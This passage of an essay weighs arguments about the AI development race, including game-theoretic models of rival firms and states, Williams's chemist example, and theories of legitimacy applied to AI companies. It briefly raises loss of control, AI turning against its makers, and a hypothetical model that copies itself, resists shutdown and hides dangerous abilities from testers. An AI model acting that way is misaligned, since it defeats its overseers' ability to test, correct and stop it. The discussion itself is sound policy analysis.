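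Rivals can also follow when one company weakens its safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax some of its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic gave a similar reason ten months later when it dropped its pledge to pause.

The evidence on speed gives this defence less support. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safer alternative to Google, but when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and the company released a competing chatbot within months. Google would very likely have moved more slowly without ChatGPT.

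Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, explaining the following year that it did not want to speed up the field. This may have delayed the rush by a few months, but it did not stop OpenAI. Developers can fairly cite this as evidence that one company's refusal achieves little. But Anthropic did not stay behind the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic is now winning the race and tells investors it could compete for a market worth $30 trillion. A forecast like that gives other companies a strong reason to invest.

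Theory also suggests that an extra competitor can do harm. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a model in which firms see enormous value in being the first to build human-level AI. As more firms enter the market, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The firms in the model are hypothetical, so the result gives us a reason to expect added competition to make real firms hurry, but no estimate of how much.

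The record supports both the claim that Anthropic improved some of its rivals' practices and the claim that it made the race faster. It does not show which effect was larger, and nobody can rerun the past ten years without Anthropic to find out. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that by November Anthropic faced growing criticism from the AI safety community it had once counted as its closest ally.

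### Whether it would happen anyway

Karpf thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable. Even without regulation, "someone will build it" can mean that another company would build the same system next month, or that somebody would build something like it within thirty years. The second claim is much easier to believe, but it is a poor excuse for building now. If a company's withdrawal would delay a dangerous system by two years, the company does make a difference, and Amodei himself thinks a delay that long could greatly reduce the risk.

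Followers may catch up quickly. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic described GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, as nearly equal to Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos. But followers are faster partly because they can see which methods work and may be able to train their models on the leader's outputs. The eight months therefore show how quickly others catch up with Anthropic, but they might have taken much longer to build the same model if nobody had built Mythos.

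The belief that others will build it anyway can also help make itself true. Suppose five companies would each prefer that nobody built superintelligence, but each expects the other four to continue, so all five continue. Each is right about the others, but together they have created the situation that each uses as its excuse. They could change this only by acting together.

Game theorists call one form of this problem a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if both had held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Altman said then that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, went further, saying, "To survive,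 we must coordinate to slow down the race."

Companies may not always be in a prisoner's dilemma, however. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the more advanced firm's technology goes beyond what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The paper finds that firms with equally advanced technology can both pause while they are only a little beyond the safe point, but race once they are far beyond it. Perhaps safety research would then take too long to catch up for a pause to be worthwhile.

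These firms care only about profit, and the paper notes that concern for the rest of society would make holding back easier. But racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology. Rivals should therefore agree to slow down early, since an agreement may become harder to keep as the danger grows.

The strength of this argument also depends on how far ahead a company is. If a small AI company slows down, others will simply overtake it. The leading companies have some influence over the pace of development, because others would need some months to overtake them. They can also do things a small company can't, such as offering to stop if their main rival does, or persuading a government to bind them both. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier so completely that the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, an agreement between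 just those two could slow progress at the frontier.

This is a problem for the "race to the top". Anthropic wants to lead because a leader has more influence over other developers, but the more influence it has, the weaker its claim that the AI race would go on just the same without it.

### George the chemist

Taking part may still be wrong even if someone else would build the technology anyway and a careful company lowers the total risk. The best-known example of why comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who in 1973 described George, a chemist with a young family who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the colleague replies that the research will go on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such scruples and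 will probably do it more zealously.

If only the consequences matter, George should obviously take the job and work slowly. Williams thought George would be right to refuse. He argued that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do that we don't have for what others do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the convictions he has built his life around, and a theory that requires him to drop it whenever someone worse is waiting for the job leaves him no integrity.

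Unlike George, Amodei doesn't oppose the technology he works on, so building it doesn't betray his convictions. Williams's appeal to integrity applies more strongly to an engineer who thinks nobody should build superintelligence but takes a job at a frontier laboratory anyway.

But George fills a post that already exists, and he reduces the harm by doing the work badly. Anthropic's founders added another laboratory to the field, and by Amodei's account the strategy works best if that laboratory does the work better than anyone else. George's case would be closer to Anthropic's if he opened a second weapons laboratory with strong security and tried to make it the best in the world.

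A good reply to Williams is that if George refuses and the zealous man develops a weapon that kills thousands, their families could fairly ask what George's clear conscience was worth. This reply is especially strong for AI, because the risk falls on everyone. If a careful company cuts everyone's risk from 20% to 15%, each person has a reason to be glad that it exists. The company sacrifices nobody, unlike a surgeon who kills one patient and uses his organs to save five others.

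Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 essay, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". He took it more seriously than Williams did, because he thought consequences matter most. But he warned that people who use it tend to overlook side effects, such as encouraging others to join in.

Glover also rejected the related excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They feel bad, so next time each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, yet no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any villager. Glover thought it absurd that the bandits could become innocent by spreading out the theft, and held each responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

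The same reasoning applies to a company that says its work brings superintelligence forward by only a few weeks. If ten companies each bring it forward by five weeks, together they take away almost a year that researchers could have used to make it safer.

### The argument from China

The geopolitical version adds a claim about who should have power. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. Supporters of racing assume that someone could build it soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that it matters a great deal who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. They add that AGI would bring great benefits, and that researchers can learn how to make advanced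 AI safe only by working with it.

The two philosophers grant these assumptions at first and argue that racing would still be a mistake. Even a country that keeps its AI under control could face a war started by a rival that feared domination, or a slow transfer of power to machines because each firm or ministry that relies on them gains an advantage. Better engineering would not prevent these outcomes. Laws and treaties might, but a race leaves less time to make them. A race also makes safety tests less useful, since discovering that a system is dangerous helps little if the country can't risk stopping.

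They then question whether the winner would dominate. A small lead may not be enough, and a large one is hard to keep, because spies can steal a model and a frightened rival can sabotage or bomb a data centre. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he too asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

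Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how their argument changes a country's choice by giving each outcome a score. Only the order of the scores matters, not their exact size:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
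| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the last row, a country does best by holding back if its rival does too, so each mainly needs to be able to trust the other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion depends mostly on the final change. In the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their conclusion therefore requires cooperation to be both possible and very valuable, which supporters of racing doubt. Even in the last row, a country that is certain its rival will race scores higher by racing too. They don't say what a country should do in that case, but reply that nobody is ever certain to race, and that racing gives a rival a reason to race too.

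In 2025, they thought that no real race to AGI had begun, and cited research that found no good evidence that China was pursuing AGI. It has become harder to say that the American government isn't racing. In The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha quotes Trump saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei's call to slow down has not reassured China, because he also wants to keep chips from it. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called his essay an attempt to preserve American dominance. However, the two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

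### A model of two rival states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the question mathematically. Most of them work at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model has not been peer-reviewed, and it is not wholly independent of the argument above because Dung is also a co-author.

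In the model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both of them, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. If a pausing state wins, there is no such risk. Their choices depend on four things:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, if the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
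- The cost of losing control is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can. When it is high, a lead is worth less.

Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model). Racing against a state that has paused then raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If a catastrophe would cost 5, a win by racing is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5, or 0.10. Since the state wins 82% of the time and gets nothing when it loses, racing is worth 0.08. If it pauses as well, it has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.50. The same formula gives the other values:

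| Cost of losing control | Pause, if rival pauses | Race, if rival pauses | Pause, if rival races | Race, if rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these three results Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. For evenly matched rivals, Preemption changes to Trust when the cost reaches about 1.6, and Trust changes to Safe Harmony at about 8.9. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, these thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9, so politicians who say that the winner will take everything make an agreement harder to reach.

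A cost of 5 means that a government would rather accept certain defeat than win with more than a one-in-six chance of catastrophe. That is not an extreme view, since many citizens would probably rather live in the world's second power than take that gamble, though their leaders might disagree.

The fourth result, Subversion, occurs when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and the harm from a catastrophe is set at 2. The leader should pause even if its rival races. But the rival should race if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

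Sinha thinks Amodei's September essay describes this situation. He objects that the trailing state stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it runs short of chips. The formula supports him. A state this far behind will join a pause only if the cost is above about 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two are level, so falling behind makes it more willing to gamble. Chip controls could still make the gamble less likely to succeed, which is what Amodei wants from them.

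Pausing works out better in the model than it would in the real world. When both states pause, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence, but without any risk, which resembles perfectly careful development more than a ban. The model also assumes that the states choose only once and that each can see the other's choice, whereas a real government would have to find out whether its rival had secretly continued. The model does show that racing is not always in a state's interest, even if the state cares only about itself.

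### Whether the winner would control it

The argument from China works only if the winner of the race can control what it builds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think it could not. In *Aligned to whom?*, on the book's website, they argue that nobody can yet give an AI system any particular goal, so it makes no difference whose goals would be best. They call a superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". If they are right, a superintelligence built by a careful company or a democracy would kill the same people as one built by a careless company or a dictatorship, and joining the race could only bring the disaster forward.

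People often cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent for racing, since the United States feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, points out that a bomb that worked as designed would destroy its target and leave its makers unharmed. A superintelligence could work very well and still turn against its makers.

Those who expect advanced AI to be controllable, such as Amodei, reply that careful developers can make the risk very small, partly by examining what happens inside their systems. He also expects well-built AI to help defend against badly built AI. If he is right, it matters greatly who builds advanced AI first. But he hasn't shown that these methods will work on a system much more intelligent than its makers, and Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that no method could.

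Someone who is unsure has to weigh both possibilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing raises a democracy's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, but the haste raises the chance of losing control from 10% to 25%, whoever wins. The chance of a superintelligence under democratic control then rises from 45% to 60%, the chance of one under authoritarian control falls from 45% to 15%, and the chance of one that nobody controls rises from 10% to 25%.

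Racing is then worthwhile only for someone who thinks an authoritarian victory is closer in value to a catastrophe than to a democratic victory. A person who regards life under a permanent foreign dictatorship as little better than death could reasonably accept that. If the catastrophe is human extinction, it is harder to accept on behalf of people who already live under dictatorships, because they would die to spare others a system of government they have survived.

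### What the argument could justify

At most, the argument could justify one particular company taking part. The company would need good evidence that others would build advanced AI at nearly the same time without it, and that its participation lowers the total risk even after counting how much it speeds the others up. Even then, the argument could justify only participation that lowers the risk. A company that joined to make the race safer couldn't use the same argument to justify releasing a model early because it needed the revenue.

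The argument can't show that the race itself is acceptable. Every company could be right that the others would be worse without it, and the total risk could still be far too high. Similarly, a soldier may be right that his replacement would kill more civilians, but that doesn't make the war just.

If a company builds advanced AI only because others would build it anyway, it should want everyone to stop together, since that would remove its reason for building. Amodei, however, calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, so he can't be relying on that argument alone. He also thinks the benefits are worth the remaining risk, and he has to defend that judgement separately.

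Lowering a risk also doesn't give a company the right to decide for the people exposed to it. If Anthropic really had cut a Lagos baker's risk of death from 20% to 15%, it would have done her a great service. She could be grateful and still ask who had given Anthropic authority over the remaining 15%.

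## What legitimacy means and whether building AI requires it

The baker's question is about legitimacy, an idea philosophers developed mainly for governments. Suppose a general seizes power in a country and then rules it well. He builds hospitals, appoints honest judges, cuts crime and takes nothing for himself. Most people would say something is still wrong with his position, and theories of legitimacy are attempts to explain what it is.

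In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the American philosopher A. John Simmons defines a state's legitimacy as a moral right to be the only one imposing binding duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to use force against those who don't. AI companies claim no such right over the public, but they can endanger people without giving them orders. The question about AI therefore concerns legitimacy in the wider sense, the standing to make a decision that binds or endangers others.

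Simmons separates legitimacy from justification. Justifying a kind of state means answering objections to it by showing that it is morally acceptable and that people are better off with it than with no state. The general's government might pass this test, but Simmons thinks it would still have no right to rule any particular person. He compares states with businesses. An insurance company can be efficient, charitable and cheap, but that doesn't entitle it to enroll you and charge you without your consent.

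Good results don't settle whether power is legitimate either, just as the engineers' better judgement gave them no authority over the dam. Nor does legality, since it depends on what the law says. The general broke the law when he seized power, but he can write a new constitution under which everything he does afterwards may be lawful.

The sociologist Max Weber used the word differently. For him, a government is legitimate if its people believe it is, whether because of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. This perceived legitimacy helps social scientists predict whether people will obey. Simmons objects that it can't be what gives a ruler the right to rule, because the general could then acquire that right by indoctrinating schoolchildren. Similarly, clever advertising could make the public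 trust an AI company without giving the company the right to endanger them. A bad opinion poll wouldn't prove that the company lacked that right either, because people can also distrust a government that has the right to govern.

### Where the right to decide comes from

Consent is the oldest of the main modern answers. Simmons follows John Locke in holding that a state has a right to rule only those people who have actually agreed to it, so the same state can be legitimate for one person and illegitimate for her neighbour. The general fails this test, but so does almost every government in history, since most began in conquest and few have asked every citizen to agree. Simmons accepts this, but anyone who doesn't needs another account. And no one could get unanimous consent for a risk that falls on eight billion people.

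Immanuel Kant thought people had a duty to live under a state, because nobody's rights are secure without one. Simmons replies that this doesn't explain why they must obey the particular state they happen to live in. The same objection applies to the argument that the world needs a careful company at the frontier. That need would be a reason for somebody to fill the role, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic has the right to.

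A second account bases legitimacy on fair democratic procedure. People who disagree about what is good still have to act together, and a vote in which everyone counts equally gives even the losers a reason to accept the result. The philosopher David Estlund points out that tossing a coin is also fair. Defenders of democracy answer that a vote, unlike a coin toss, takes account of what people think and treats them as equals whose judgement matters. The general fails this test too, even if he passes the same laws that a parliament would have passed.

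The legal philosopher Joseph Raz based authority on the service it provides. On his account, someone has authority over a person who will do better at what she already has reason to do by following his directions than by relying on her own judgement. Pilots already have reason to avoid collisions, and they avoid more of them by obeying air traffic controllers than by deciding for themselves when to land. A controller's order therefore replaces the pilot's judgement, rather than being one more thing to weigh. By this standard the general could have authority over vaccination and none over what newspapers print.

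According to Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Estlund calls inferring a right to command from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietitian may know far better than you do what you should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to make you eat it.

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) considers both procedure and results in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, starting from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Decisions have input legitimacy if they come from the preferences of the people they bind, and output legitimacy if they serve those people's common interest. Either alone can fail, since a government that needs everyone's agreement may never solve anything, and a majority that can act quickly may mistreat everyone else. Scharpf therefore counts protection from abuse of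 power, through courts and individual rights, as part of output legitimacy.

The general has no input legitimacy, and even his output legitimacy is shaky, because nothing stops him from dismissing his honest judges tomorrow. Developers are in a similar position. When Amodei defends Anthropic by pointing to future cures and the example it sets for its rivals, he appeals to outputs. If he is right, that helps to justify what the company does, but it doesn't give the company any input legitimacy.

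The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the possibility that undemocratic decisions could be legitimate in an emergency, when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust and the democratic process is failing. A company that says it must build superintelligence before a careless rival does comes close to claiming this exception. The threat may be large enough, and governments may well be failing to deal with it. But the evidence about what to do is not robust, since people who agree about the danger disagree about whether to race, slow down or stop.

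### A lawful act that endangers everyone

Suppose a company begins an experiment with a 5% chance of killing everyone on Earth, and no law forbids it. The company is acting legally, but the legislature hasn't authorised the experiment and may never have heard of it. To authorise it, the people affected or their representatives would have to give the company the power to decide, and they don't do that merely by having no law against it.

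Raz's account doesn't help the company much, because the company gives the baker no directions to follow. At most, the company could say that she would do better to trust its judgement about the risk than her own. Rost notes that Raz's account depends on people being able to assess an authority's record, and nobody has a record of building superintelligence safely.

Publishing the plan wouldn't be enough to make it legitimate either. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, which sets out the principles the model should follow. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, but "Seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy", and letting people read a decision doesn't give them a say in it.

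If the legislature debated the experiment and voted to allow it, the company would have authorisation from the voters of one country. The experiment might still be a terrible idea, and Scharpf's limits on what a majority may do would still apply. The first atomic test was somewhere in between, since Groves and Oppenheimer acted under the president's authority but almost nobody in Congress knew.

### The liberty to invent

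All of this assumes that a company needs legitimacy. Anderson Cooper of CBS made the same assumption when he interviewed Amodei for *60 Minutes*. He told Amodei that nobody had voted on AI, then asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman. "No one", Amodei replied, and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions.

A November 2026 article in Townhall, a conservative outlet, replies that nobody should have elected them. It argues that fear outweighs everything else, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. In its view, entrepreneurs answer to the market, which punishes bad risks and shows what people really want. It adds that a vote can make a decision legitimate without making it competent, and that an economy depends on competence.

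Locke offers a better version of this argument. He said people may form a political society without asking outsiders because it "injures not the freedom of the rest", who are left as they were. The same is true of most businesses. A company that makes a new kind of bicycle gives nobody orders, and nobody has to buy one. It must obey the law and pay for any damage, but it needs no mandate because it isn't exercising power over anyone.

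The economist Friedrich Hayek also argued, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), that nobody knows in advance which new ideas will turn out well, so a society learns by letting a few people try things that most would have rejected. The majority can then copy what works. If the majority had to approve each experiment first, it could test only ideas it already accepted. When the United States approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, Connecticut's elected legislators still banned all contraception, and they did so until the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1965.

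Whether a majority vote is likely to be right depends heavily on how well voters understand the question. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters err independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority in a large group is much more likely to be right than any one voter. If each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right 74% of the time in a group of about 1,000 voters and 98% of the time in a group of 10,000. But if each has only a 49% chance, the majority in the larger group will be wrong 98% of the time. Someone who thinks ordinary people misjudge new technology can therefore expect a referendum to make things worse. Those who base legitimacy on equality would answer that voters are entitled to make their own mistakes.

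The liberty view is right about bicycles and probably about most software, but it is harder to defend for AI companies, which already exercise some power over people. In *Lecture I*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes how companies govern much of online life through the algorithms that connect people. He thinks such power can be acceptable if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and is held by someone with the authority to use it. His earlier *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) gives some weight to the argument that users accepted this power by agreeing to the terms and conditions, but that argument doesn't apply to people who never signed up.

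The bigger difficulty is Locke's condition, because a developer that puts the chance of disaster at 25% can't say that it leaves everyone else as they were. John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of letting people live as they choose, allowed society to restrict conduct that harms others. He considered trade a social act that society could in principle regulate, and he defended free trade because it worked better, not because merchants had a right to be left alone.

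Markets don't solve this problem, because they respond to customers, and most of the people at risk from a dangerous system take no part in the sale. A company can also lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of killing everyone. Leaving aside their own lives, its shareholders stand to lose $10 billion on average. At the price Americans put on avoiding death, the same risk costs the public about $800 trillion, or 80,000 times as much.

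Townhall itself says that democracy is appropriate for deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches. If advanced AI would give its makers power over everyone else, that principle supports asking the public.

### A green light as well as guardrails

Lazar made the opposite case with Alex Pascal, a former adviser in the Biden White House, in an essay for Harvard's Ash Center. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, object that the public debate has been only about guardrails, the rules that make a technology less harmful. They want a democratic green light, a decision about whether to build AGI at all. By AGI they mean a system that matches the median human at every kind of mental work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

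1. In a democracy, the people should decide together on choices that will profoundly change everyone's life.
2. AGI could change people's lives more than any earlier invention.
3. Building it is a choice, because nothing makes its arrival inevitable.
4. A few people at a few companies are making that choice.
5. So the people should decide whether to build it.

As evidence for the third step, Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning, which societies chose to hold back. This shows that restraint is possible, but cloning was an easy case because no one expected it to create a trillion-dollar market or a military advantage.

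The first step is the weakest. Printing changed everyone's life, but it would have been wrong to hold a democratic vote on whether to allow it. Religions, novels and scientific theories can also change a society profoundly, and no majority should be able to forbid them in advance. Mill denied that people who lose out to a competitor have any right to protection, so on his view a weaver could not demand a vote on the power loom. The step is much stronger if it covers only choices that put people in serious danger against their will. The argument for requiring a democratic green light then rests on the risk of catastrophe, and the changes AGI might bring to jobs and culture support it less than Lazar and Pascal suppose.

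They draw an important distinction between democratic input and democratic control. A company that consults the public still chooses the questions and decides which answers to use, and it will come under pressure to ignore any that threaten its investors' returns. They therefore propose strong public oversight and a public developer alongside the private ones.

The public can authorize AI development through legislation, without the referendum on every new model that the liberty view tends to assume is necessary. Americans have never voted on a particular drug, but Congress passed a law that requires approval before a company may sell one. Legislators could require similar approval for the few most dangerous AI systems and leave the rest of the industry alone. But the attack on Hugging Face showed that approval would have to come before testing, not just before sale.

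### Living at someone else's mercy

Philip Pettit thinks that being in someone's power is bad even if that person never uses it. He is the leading modern defender of republicanism, a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) takes from that tradition the example of a slave whose master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave is still unfree, because he can do so only as long as his master allows it. Pettit calls this condition domination and defines freedom as its absence.

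It explains what is wrong with the general's rule, however kind it is. It may also explain why the baker has a complaint even if Anthropic is the most careful company in the world. A careful developer is better for her than a reckless one, but the company can still decide to wait another year or to go ahead, and nothing she says can affect that decision.

But domination usually means power over what other people do, and Anthropic does not want to control anyone in Lagos. Philosophers have tried to extend the idea to danger. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, describes the republican view that people are unfree if they face a risk of arbitrary interference. *Imposing Risks* argues that exposing people to a higher risk can itself create a relationship of domination, or of exploitation if it takes unfair advantage of their vulnerability.

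*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) begins with self-driving cars that Google was testing in Chandler, Arizona. In 2018, some residents slashed the cars' tyres, threw rocks at them and waved guns. One of the cars had nearly hit a resident's ten-year-old son. The danger was surely part of their grievance, but they may also have been angry that a company was using their streets for tests they had no way to refuse.

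If every unwanted danger counted as domination, every driver would dominate every pedestrian. A republican can reply that drivers need licences, which the law can take away. Domination requires unchecked power, and the remedy is a check that the powerful can't ignore. This argument supports a continuing power to stop AI projects, which is a little different from requiring approval beforehand. An agency able to halt dangerous training might be enough even if the public never voted on AI. A single vote would not be enough, because people who approved a project but could never stop it would still be dominated, like a slave allowed to choose his master.

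In a 2023 book, Niko Kolodny, a philosopher sympathetic to republicanism, challenged the central place it gives to this kind of freedom. He puts more weight on equality, and on nobody being subordinate to anyone else. The choice between these theories matters little for the baker, because a stranger in San Francisco who decides how much danger she will live with has both power over her and a higher standing than she does.

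Rost points out that on Pettit's view, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would itself dominate people who had no effective way to overrule it. Everyone might therefore be dominated even if the developer succeeded completely.

### What separates AI from the car

Cars, like AI, were developed without a public vote, and they have killed tens of millions of people. Pedestrians who never wanted cars could not avoid them. So neither the scale of the harm nor people's inability to avoid it is enough to show that a technology needs advance permission, unless societies were wrong to allow cars without it.

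Societies could, however, correct their mistakes with cars. The United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T. Many people died because of that delay, but legislators could still pass the law. The internet has been similar so far. Guardrails work for technologies like these because people can add them after seeing what goes wrong, which would be impossible after extinction or a permanent loss of control. The green-light view therefore depends most on the harm being irreversible.

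It also depends on the other two. If people could avoid the danger by not using AI, each person could decide whether to take the risk, as people do with skydiving. If the danger threatened only one village, the villagers or their council could decide on their own, as they might about a quarry.

The builders' own forecast doesn't make AI more dangerous, but it is evidence that the danger is real. In 2008, two men asked an American court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The court dismissed the case. If an accusation like that were enough to require a public vote, anyone could block any experiment. But the physicists who built the collider denied the danger, with good reason, because cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying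 anything. The people building advanced AI say the danger is real, and they have no comparable reason for confidence.

Barkett argues that developers present AGI as a private achievement so significant for civilisation that it gives them authority over how it develops. But the more a product will affect everyone, the weaker its maker's claim to need nobody's permission.

Someone who agrees with Yann LeCun that there is no risk of extinction can reasonably reject the need for approval and settle for the rules that apply to carmakers. But this position requires great confidence that LeCun is right. Someone who thinks he is 90% likely to be right, and would put the risk at 10% if he is wrong, should still put the overall risk at 1%, far above anything regulators allow for a nuclear reactor. Amodei can't rely on LeCun's doubts, because he doesn't share them.

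Lazar and Pascal have another argument for people who doubt that AI will escape control. If AGI does everything better than people can, governments will be tempted to hand it one task after another, until it sets society's priorities as well as carrying them out. Democracy could end this way without any machine disobeying an order, and might be impossible to restore. But a government could refuse each step, so this argument supports limits on how governments use AI better than it supports a ban on building it.

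A sceptic could also accept a conditional rule, under which companies need permission only after outside testers find that a model has specified dangerous abilities, such as being able to copy itself and resist shutdown. If the sceptic is right, no model will ever have those abilities, and the rule will cost companies little more than the testing. The rule would reassure everyone else less, because a capable model might hide those abilities, and somebody would still have to choose the tests.

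## The case for and against leaving the decision to companies

For now, AI companies choose most of those tests and decide what to train and when to release it. When Dario Amodei appeared on *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. In that interview, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. He answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," as Fortune (2025) reported.

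CBS broadcast the exchange on 16 November 2025. The clip circulated again a year later, when Bolt (2026) discussed it in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, the Townhall article that defends leaving AI to entrepreneurs. Anthropic was worth $183 billion when Amodei gave that answer and about $2 trillion when the clip resurfaced.

His answer doesn't settle who should decide. Nobody elects surgeons or airline pilots, and most people are glad to leave operations and landings to them.

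### Knowledge, speed and several centres of power

The people who train a model know things about it that outsiders don't, such as which odd behaviours appeared during training and how hard they were to correct. A government could hire its own experts, but it would have to outbid the companies. Karpf says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year.

Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI stopped part of its training within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, when a legislature might not yet have acted. In a February 2026 podcast quoted in the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, Amodei said he liked the idea of representative governments having input into Claude's principles, but wouldn't do it today "because the legislative process is so slow". A company can quickly correct a bad rule, whereas a bad law may last for decades. But a company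 can drop a good rule just as quickly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

Another argument is that several companies are safer than one government. If a single state project built superintelligence, whoever ran that state would control it. Amodei told CBS in September that he worried a government acting alone could misuse AI "just as easily as a single company could".

A dispute earlier in the year gives this argument some support. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, recounts that in February the US Department of Defense demanded to be able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given an American firm, and Anthropic sued. A government laboratory could hardly have refused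 such a demand.

Abiri, a law professor, draws the opposite lesson. He thinks legislatures and treaties should settle whether AI may pick bombing targets, so that the answer doesn't depend on one chief executive's courage. The refusal also didn't keep Claude out of the war. By several accounts, the US military used Claude to identify targets in Iran in March, even after a government-wide ban, because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove.

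Finally, companies answer to courts and customers. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Five customers supplied a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. They would leave if Claude began attacking their networks.

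Pressure from customers and courts works well for ordinary failures, but less well for catastrophic ones. A bank that buys Claude wants it to be reliable and to protect confidential information, but has little reason to pay more for a model that is slightly less likely to cause a global catastrophe, since the bank would get only a tiny share of that benefit. A court can award damages after a harm, but to stop a project beforehand it would have to accept evidence about a danger that nobody can measure.

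The argument from knowledge is the best of these, but it supports a smaller role than companies have now. The engineers at the dam can tell the council how strong the wall is without deciding how high the water should go. Speed matters most in an emergency, and a government could let companies stop dangerous work at once while requiring permission to start it.

### What the decision-makers stand to gain

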